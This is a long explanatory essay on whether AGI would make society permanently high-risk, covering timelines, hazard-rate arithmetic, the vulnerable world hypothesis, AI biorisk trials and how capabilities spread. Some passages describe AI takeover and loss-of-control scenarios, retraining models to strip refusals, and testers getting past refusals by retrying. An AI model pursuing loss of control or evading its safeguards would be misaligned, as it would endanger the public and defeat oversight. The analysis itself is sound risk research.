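# Would artificial general intelligence make society permanently high-risk, and is that inevitable?

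## What is a high-risk society, and what would make one inevitable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Some researchers believe that once it exists, society will live with a permanently higher chance of catastrophe, whatever anyone intends. Powerful and useful technologies tend to spread, people come to rely on them and let them make decisions, and a few organisations often end up controlling the best versions. Others think the danger is real but temporary, that governments can avoid it, or that better defences can keep it small. Much of the disagreement depends on terms that writers define differently, including AGI itself.

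### What counts as AGI, and how close it is

Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define AGI as AI with at least the range and depth of mental skills of a well-educated adult, and they score systems with the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter standard. A commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes instead of "powerful AI" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs in millions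 of copies. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most such definitions because human thinking is not itself general, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

The exact threshold probably matters less for risk than these disputes suggest. A system that was excellent at virology but very poor at contract law would fail most of the tests above, yet it could still raise the chance of catastrophe.

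Some people in the industry think AGI is already here. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI and that researchers have no generally accepted test for it. Astra's results were also uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary computer use. Researchers whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, in *Scientific American*, disagreed too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, while Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of the field, finds that Astra only does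 faster what he could do himself.

Since then AI systems have helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. People still set the research agenda and supply the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's poll of its panel in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI under the strict definition exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. That makes the overall chance by 2050 roughly 40 percent. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, said 2047. Amodei wrote in January that powerful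 AI could be one to two years away. Different definitions explain part of the gap, but his is also fairly demanding, so much of the gap seems to be disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

The panel may have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed. In September, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

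### Catastrophe and its yearly chance

Here, a catastrophe means an event that kills a large share of humanity, or a lasting collapse of social order or of human political control. Other writers define it differently, and *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the research, acknowledges that global catastrophic risk has no single precise definition. The definition used here covers more than deaths because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, a large and healthy population could remain permanently disempowered, while survivors of an enormous disaster might still rebuild.

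The hazard rate is the chance that catastrophe happens in a given period, provided none has happened yet. The economist Li Gan measures it by the month in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), but a year is more convenient for whole societies. If the hazard rates over several periods add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe during that time is 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11 percent.

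A society with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year has about a 1 percent chance of one over a century. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, the chance over a century is about 63 percent. Daily life in the two societies could still look identical, because even the second has a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in any given year.

Which of these numbers better matches the historical record depends on how severe an event must be to count. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived to conclude that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. Lesser disasters are far more common. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt counted eleven wars, famines and epidemics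 since 1500 that each killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade, or about one every fifty years. He estimates the yearly chance of an event that kills 10 percent at 1 in 500, but only the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death on his list were that deadly, so the estimate comes from a curve fitted to smaller disasters as well.

A yearly chance of 1 in 100 would be more than a hundred times the natural extinction rate, but only five times Steinhardt's rate for events that kill a tenth of humanity. Neither rate covers a peaceful but lasting loss of political control to machines, for which there is no historical rate.

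A high-risk society is one whose standing yearly chance of catastrophe is far above its earlier level, and where ordinary measures cannot quickly lower it. This is a working definition, as the field has not settled on one, and it sets no exact threshold. The second condition excludes short crises, such as a war scare that may raise the risk for a month until diplomats bring it down. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the nearest published idea, the "state of vulnerability". In that state, AI systems have, or could get for themselves, all the resources, permissions and capabilities they need to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. This is narrower than a high-risk society because it leaves out people who deliberately use AI to do harm.

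The idea that modern societies create their own dangers long predates the debate about AGI. In *Risk Society* (1986), the German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that environmental hazards had become a main product of industrial society and could no longer be regarded as a manageable side effect.

### Entry, permanence, catastrophe

People who say that AGI will make society permanently high-risk may mean that society will become high-risk, that it will stay that way, or that disaster will follow. Evidence for one of these claims can be very weak evidence for the others.

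AGI would make society high-risk if it raised the hazard rate to a high enough level. Steinhardt argues that a new technology should worry people if it shares properties with past causes of catastrophe. Those causes were epidemics, which copy themselves and adapt, and organised groups of humans, who coordinate in pursuit of power. AI can copy itself, adapts quickly to new data, and can learn to coordinate. Novelty alone is no reason to expect a higher rate, he argues, because none of the many new technologies in history has caused a catastrophe on the scale he considers. His argument rests on resemblance and gives no figure for how far the rate would rise.

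Whether the danger from AGI is permanent depends on where it comes from. Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard comes from having a capable model in use, and it builds up over time. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties are still unknown, and it builds up with each advance, however slow or fast. If the danger is mostly step hazard, it should fade once capabilities level off, but if it is mostly state hazard, it lasts as long as the systems do, unless somebody finds ways to make them safer.

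A society could become high-risk without remaining so, as a proposal that Gan analyses illustrates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping the existential risk that each leading company may impose, for example at 1 percent a month. A single company at that cap would impose the 11 percent annual risk worked out above, so even a society that followed this safety rule would be at high risk by any reasonable standard. But the group expects the most dangerous period, from the automation of software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually everything, to last about a year and a half if development proceeds at full speed.

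Society could also fail to emerge from the high-risk period. In the same group's worked example, the chance of catastrophe over that year and a half is 75 percent. Temporary risk can therefore be enough for a catastrophe, and a short period of high risk can be deadlier than a century of moderate risk. Whether a permanent danger must eventually cause a catastrophe is a separate mathematical question.

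How long the danger lasts also affects how much it is worth doing to reduce it. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad found across a range of models that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for working to reduce existential risk, because surviving this century is worth less if the next one is just as dangerous. Pessimists therefore have a stronger case for making survival the overriding priority if the danger is temporary.

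### How AGI could raise the hazard rate

Most of the argument that AGI would make society high-risk rests on four mechanisms: diffusion, dependence, delegation and concentration. Capabilities that a few laboratories hold today could diffuse to a great many people, including some who want to kill on a large scale. Amodei worries about this most in biology. Hospitals, power grids and markets could come to depend on the same few AI systems, so that one shared flaw could make many of them fail at once (a common-mode failure). People could keep delegating more authority to AI systems because it saves money or wins contests, until nobody can direct or stop them. Power could become concentrated in whoever holds the most powerful AI, who could escape the checks that other people's labour and consent now provide. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a "tail risk" in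 which AGI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions.

The risks from diffusion and concentration are hard for policymakers to reduce together, because keeping a capability in few hands limits how many people can misuse it but gives more power to those who hold it.

### Two senses of "inevitable"

"The high-risk society is inevitable" can mean that AGI is unavoidable and will make society high-risk, or only that society will become high-risk if AGI arrives. Many people believe that AGI is unavoidable or that it would make society high-risk, but not both. They may be sure that AGI is coming but expect good defences to keep the hazard rate down, or they may be sure that AGI would be ruinous and conclude that nobody should build it. Only someone who holds both beliefs is committed to saying that society will become high-risk whatever it does.

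Amodei thinks that entering a high-risk period is unavoidable but that catastrophe is avoidable. In January he called the period ahead a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", and thought the creation of powerful AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. The same essay calls the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling". He thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully, although Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that his optimism depends on AI leaders and governments taking the threats more seriously than they do. The word "adolescence" suggests that he does not expect the high risk to be permanent.

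He has since changed his view of the first half. In January he held that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". By September he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. Dave Karpf goes further in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He does not trust AI companies to supervise themselves, but he argues that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what is profitable to build. The January view came from someone close to the technology, and he reversed it within eight months. That is a reason to treat claims that AI cannot be slowed as political forecasts, which can be wrong.

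"Inevitable" in this debate is usually better read as "very hard to prevent", since hardly anyone means a probability of one. Stix and colleagues come close to the literal sense. They think society is likely to reach a state of vulnerability unless it handles the pressures to deploy AI strategically, and highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat in the long run, because even AI with the right goals can malfunction. But they give no numerical estimate, and their "loss of control" includes both human extinction and damage that people can contain, though at great expense.

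The most pessimistic position is that society will unavoidably become high-risk and that disaster is then likely. The Apollo Research argument supports much of this, although Stix and colleagues still think that governance and technical controls could prevent the triggering event indefinitely. Carl Shulman, as summarised in the EA Forum's entry on the "time of perils", thinks civilisation can outlast the danger, probably within a few centuries, as wealth and technology bring protections such as cheap detection and sterilisation. Advocates of restraint want to keep society from becoming high-risk at all by not building the most dangerous systems, at least for now. *Keep The Future Human* argues that society is not ready for AGI-level systems and that building them very soon could go badly. Advocates of resilience expect dangerous capabilities to exist anyway, and would focus on withstanding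 and recovering from harm, whoever causes it.

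## Could AGI put mass destruction within reach of small groups?

The spread of AI capabilities is most dangerous if some of them let a few people cause enormous harm. Nuclear weapons can cause that much harm, but a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. Some future technology might be just as destructive and much easier to make.

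### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can un-invent a technology, so no ball goes back into the urn. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, since its technology policy has not been especially careful or wise.

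Bostrom's main thought experiment changes one fact of physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose he had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. To persuade his colleagues not to publish, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. A government could close physics departments, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the idea. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide them. Even in the version Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities and governments keep order with constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions.

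The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that over 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
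- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed, because the default condition could change. He discusses much stronger policing and global governance as ways to change it.

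The thought experiment about easy nuclear weapons illustrates what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors such as states have both the means and an incentive to devastate civilisation. For example, if either superpower in the Cold War could have destroyed the other's missiles in a surprise attack, both would have had a strong reason to strike first. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each gain from doing slight damage that adds up to devastation, as could happen if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is.

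Type 0 is accidental devastation from a risk that nobody recognised in time. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. In 1954 they calculated that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the calculation of the yield rather than the one about the atmosphere.

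Small groups matter most for Type 1 vulnerabilities. A weapon that does more damage per use can create one even if it is harder to make. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If it were one small nuclear bomb, the great majority of cities might escape destruction, but if it were a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

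A vulnerability can close if somebody develops an affordable protection. If no protection is possible and the technology is never lost, the world would stay vulnerable and society would be permanently high-risk, although the hypothesis gives no reason to expect AGI in particular to be the cause.

### Nielsen's "recipe for ruin"

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, connects the hypothesis to artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform humans at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. This is a higher threshold than AGI. He calls a technology a "recipe for ruin" if it is cheap and easy to make and deploy, and could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of it. This is more extreme than Bostrom's black ball, which could be expensive and difficult to make.

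Nielsen accepts that AI is not the root of the problem. If a recipe for ruin exists, it exists because of how physics and biology work, and human scientists might find it eventually. Superintelligence could find it centuries sooner, or find one that humans never would have. It would also greatly reduce the expertise and resources needed to use it. He considers several candidates, including engineered viruses and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. (Many of the scientists who had worked towards mirror life have since given it up.)

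Nielsen acknowledges that nobody knows of a recipe for ruin today. His belief that one probably exists rests mostly on intuition. He describes a long exchange with an acquaintance who thinks this extremely unlikely, and concedes that neither of them can prove their view.

One person can start a fire for nothing and cause billions of dollars in damage. Nielsen uses this example to counter the common intuition that immense destruction cannot be cheap and easy. Such fires happen even though the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014, on top of $55 billion in losses. The example refutes the idea that damage is always proportional to effort. But society has lived with fire for millennia by building defences into almost everything, and a single fire does not spread around the world. A contagious pathogen can, which is why most of the debate about small groups concerns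 biology.

### Ability and motive

Even if a recipe for ruin existed, somebody would have to want to use it. Amodei argues that people who want to kill on a huge scale are rarely able to, and that AI could change this. He starts from the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), in which Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would not require large facilities or rare raw materials. Joy feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals" and wanted society to give up whole areas of technology. Amodei thinks that remedy is too pessimistic but the warning was prescient.

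Amodei quotes a passage from Joy about materials and facilities, and adds a claim about people. Somebody who could release a plague today is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose. Such people seldom want to commit mass murder, so ability and motive may be negatively correlated. There are exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei fears that AI could guide a disturbed loner through the work step by step, over weeks or months, giving the loner a virologist's abilities without the temperament that usually goes with them.

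One objection is that many known terrorists were fairly well educated. Amodei replies that if an attack takes great skill, the people who succeed will be skilled even if most people with the motive are not. That is reasonable, but it makes his claim hard to test against past attacks, because would-be killers who lacked the skill mostly left no record.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo complicates the arguments on both sides. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific expertise, and its leaders were actively trying to bring about the apocalypse, so one group had both the motive and the education. Nielsen worries that AI would increase the supply of "apocalyptic competence" among such groups. Yet Aum also tried to make biological weapons, under a member who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, and failed. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed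 14 people. Money, education and intent were not enough for mass destruction at the time, and it is unclear how much of what Aum lacked AI could supply.

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he rarely hears, is that few attackers would choose a biological attack even if they could carry one out. Such an attack may well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and could take months of patient work. He replies that motives change, that ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have been very patient, and that the motive "only has to materialize once". He would still bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he worries about the risk across millions of people over several years.

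### An illustrative sum

An example with invented numbers, which are not an estimate of the real risk, shows how these factors combine. Suppose that a billion people use a capable AI system, that 1 in 10 million of them attempts a catastrophic attack each year, and that 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds. There would be 100 attempts a year, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100, or about 1 percent. Because this chance is small, it is close to the product of the three factors, so a tenfold change in any one of them changes the risk about tenfold.

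| Assumptions changed | Attempts a year | Yearly chance of a success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1% |
| 100 million users | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million users makes an attempt | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds | 100 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 million attempts succeeds | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1 million users makes an attempt, and 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds | 1,000 | 63% |

These assumptions give results ranging from negligible risk to nearly certain disaster within a few years, though none of them looks absurd. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", people whom no threat of punishment would deter, though not all of them would make an attempt every year.

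The same arithmetic shows why Amodei's link between ability and motive matters. Suppose that without AI only 100,000 people have the necessary skill, that the same 1 in 10 million of them makes an attempt each year, and that 1 attempt in 10 succeeds. The yearly risk is then 0.1 percent. A billion AI users would pose ten times that risk, even though each attempt is a thousand times less likely to succeed.

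Bostrom expects that halving the number of people who want to attack would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent, rather than by half as this calculation implies. Nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be one, a thousand or a million. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only in the narrow range of cases where the original number would be enough and half would not.

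The calculation also assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is questionable. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that no workable method exists, and a 1 percent chance that one exists and works once in every 100 attempts. On average, an attempt still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and the risk in the first year is about 0.6 percent. But the risk over a century is only 1 percent, compared with 63 percent in the original version. The long-run danger therefore depends heavily on whether a recipe for ruin exists at all, a question Nielsen and his acquaintance could not settle.

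### Evidence from biology

Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argued that saying with confidence whether AI increases biological risk requires a sound theory of how it would do so and a robust way to test that theory. Researchers have since run much better tests, mainly of the third factor in the sum, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

AI does extremely well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about solving practical problems in the laboratory, and its makers left out explicitly hazardous material. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. The questions are hard even for experts, who scored 21.1 percent on the 107 that do not require images (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).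 Their scores are low partly because each question lists several statements, and a person must identify every correct one to get any credit.

AI also helps beginners with biology problems that they can solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments problems from eight problem sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts working without AI. Nearly 90 percent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants were probably not using them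 as effectively as they could have.

The results in a real laboratory were very different. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest randomised trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to complete tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

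Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the old argument that laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which is hard to put into words and is learned by watching and doing. Participants who used AI more were also no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this.

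AI may still have helped people in the trial. The AI group did better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, against 55 percent), and a larger share of it got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Amodei reported that, by Anthropic's measurements, models in mid-2025 might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial is compatible with a doubling but fits poorly with a tripling, though the two sets of tasks were different.

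Real attackers would face obstacles that the participants did not. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. On the other hand, the models are now more than a year old, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have some training, who can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Bostrom notes that some dangerous technologies might at first be difficult to use and require specialised equipment. AI may therefore make trained people more dangerous first.

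### What forecasters make of it

For the study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It was 0.4 percent if AI reached those capabilities but models had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

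The forecast fivefold increase suggests that AI could raise biological risk substantially, but it is for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, or about one person in 80,000. The threshold for catastrophe used here is Bostrom's, 15 percent of humanity, which is more than a billion people. The forecasts do not estimate how often an attack would reach that scale.

The institute also asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists, who know the work best, were the furthest off, at 40 percent. After learning the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of the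 chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The survey defined a major outbreak slightly more broadly than the earlier study did, also including outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage.

The same forecasters said that if a later trial found AI users five times as likely to succeed as people with only the internet, they would put the risk at 0.7 percent. They do not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7 percent success in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11 percent in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, since AI has improved faster on benchmarks than most forecasters expected.

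None of these medians is very reliable. In the first round of the survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Forecasters also seem reluctant to raise their estimates when conditions they set in advance are met. By the time of the survey, o3 had already beaten most individual virologists on a troubleshooting test, the kind of result that forecasters had earlier expected to push the risk towards 1.5 percent, yet the median was still 0.3 percent. The two forecasts don't contradict each other, because they came from different people and the earlier one also depended on other capabilities. But the gap suggests that experts now take written tests less seriously as a sign of danger than they did when AI was still failing such tests.

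### Would well-aligned AI prevent it?

Nielsen thinks the problem cannot be solved by alignment, meaning training AI to act as people intend, which here includes refusing to help cause mass destruction. Militaries, some open-source groups and people who value truth above all will want models without restrictions. He also thinks these models are easier to build, because understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear goal with an objective standard, while deciding what a model should refuse requires people who disagree to keep reaching agreement. And restrictions may be easy to remove. He cites a 2023 experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open-weight model and made it much more helpful with dangerous questions about pandemic pathogens.

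More controversially, he claims that much alignment work has made the danger worse. Safety researchers developed training on human feedback, which made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product, and its success drew huge sums into the race to build stronger systems. As a result, society gets more capable AI sooner, with no better protection against what it makes possible.

In a postscript to the essay, Nielsen answers several critics, including Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who argued that if a single AI system comes to dominate the world, its alignment matters most. Nielsen agrees that alignment would matter then, but replies that companies will pay for it anyway because it makes their products attractive. He concludes that people who want to reduce the risk should work on things the market neglects, such as governance and defence. This seems too quick, because companies that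 have good reason to make a chatbot polite and useful won't necessarily make a superintelligent system reliably safe.

Other readers have objected that an aligned AI could go beyond refusing requests and follow a principle of never developing technology that human institutions cannot handle. People foresaw the dangers of nuclear chain reactions and mirror life quite early, so a superintelligent system should be able to foresee others. However, the principle would bind only the systems whose makers adopted it, which is Nielsen's original point. A different objection is that AI could go rogue without any recipe for ruin, by running enough robots and infrastructure to cut people off from what they need to live. In that case, human control of AI would matter a great deal no matter how hard it is for small groups to build weapons.

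The postscript also contains a historical objection that may be the hardest to answer. People in 5000 BCE, asked to imagine a world in which each person had a thousand times as much destructive power, would probably have predicted ruin. Instead, societies developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. Nielsen accepts that better institutions helped a lot, but thinks it foolish to assume that they will improve fast enough this time. The earlier institutions took thousands of years to develop. How long society has now depends partly on how soon unrestricted systems match the best restricted ones.

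## How fast would AGI-level capabilities spread?

In late 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, were two to seven months behind the best models that companies sell on most measures. Once a model is public, its makers can no longer monitor who uses it or take it back, so the lag roughly indicates how long a dangerous capability would stay under its developer's control. Hospitals, banks and armies might not rely on that capability until much later, because access can spread in months even if adoption, meaning building AI into everyday work, takes decades.

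### Routes from one developer to many

Capabilities spread fastest through paid access, because customers can use a new model on the day it goes on sale, without owning special hardware. But the developer keeps the model's weights (the trained parameters), so it can watch for misuse, block requests and ban customers.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that publishing a model's weights permanently ends those options. Users can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them on private machines. If the model still refuses harmful requests, users can retrain it to comply, as Esvelt and colleagues did. Retraining is not always necessary. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

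Rivals can also rebuild a capability from published research and other clues. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several other developers produced their own within months, some with several times less computing power. Knowing that something can be done also helps rivals, because it gives them more reason to try.

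A company can also train its own model on a competitor's answers to a large number of questions, which the industry loosely calls distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Small copies lose a lot of ability, however. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the mathematics test AIME, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Rivals also can't easily distil a model that its developer uses only internally.

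Theft could spread AGI-level capabilities most abruptly, because a thief who copied the weights would immediately have the whole model and need only enough hardware to run it. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, doubted that the leading organisations could keep their software secret from determined and well-funded actors, who might even extort researchers. However, a government that stole a model would have little reason to share it, so theft might add only one more holder.

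Falling costs make most of these routes easier. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 126. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146 in December 2025, although Epoch AI estimates that its training took only a fifth as much computation. The cost of using models has also fallen. AISI compared two models on hacking tasks that both always solved. It paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year.

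### Cheaper computing also helps the leaders

Small developers may not catch up with the largest ones even if training keeps getting cheaper, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Greater efficiency lets more developers afford a given level of performance (the access effect). It also lets every developer, including the richest, reach a higher level with the same budget (the performance effect). The developers with the most computing power should therefore keep reaching new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread.

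In a simple model, a follower's lag behind the leader depends on effective computing power, which is the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently a developer uses it. If the leader has *k* times as much as the follower, and both totals grow by a factor of *g* each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after ln *k* / ln *g* years. With a tenfold disadvantage and tenfold yearly growth, the lag is one year. If distillation makes the follower's computing three times as useful, the disadvantage falls to 3.3 and the lag to about six months.

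The growth rate here is invented, but the disadvantage is realistic. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. Copying methods helps followers less than distillation does, since the leaders can copy too. A follower that learns a new method on the day of its release must also still spend months on a training run.

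The model also shows that the lag in months depends on the speed of progress as well as the gap in ability. If everyone's yearly growth rises from tenfold to a hundredfold, the lag halves even though the leader's advantage is unchanged. So if progress speeds up, as Amodei reported in September, and the lag stays the same, the gap in ability is growing.

Someone who wants to misuse AI, though, for example to make a pathogen, doesn't need the best model in the world, only one good enough for the attack. The leaders' advantage helps only if they or their customers use it to prepare for what everyone else will soon be able to do.

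### How far behind open-weight models are

To measure the lag, researchers usually take an open-weight model's score and look for the first closed model that did as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, another combination of benchmarks. AISI measures only hacking, using 70 short tasks, the hardest of which call for ten or more years' experience, and simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a hacking version of the Epoch index.

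| Ability and source | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General, Epoch AI | Leading models, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General, Epoch AI | Leading models, January to May 2026 | About 4 months |
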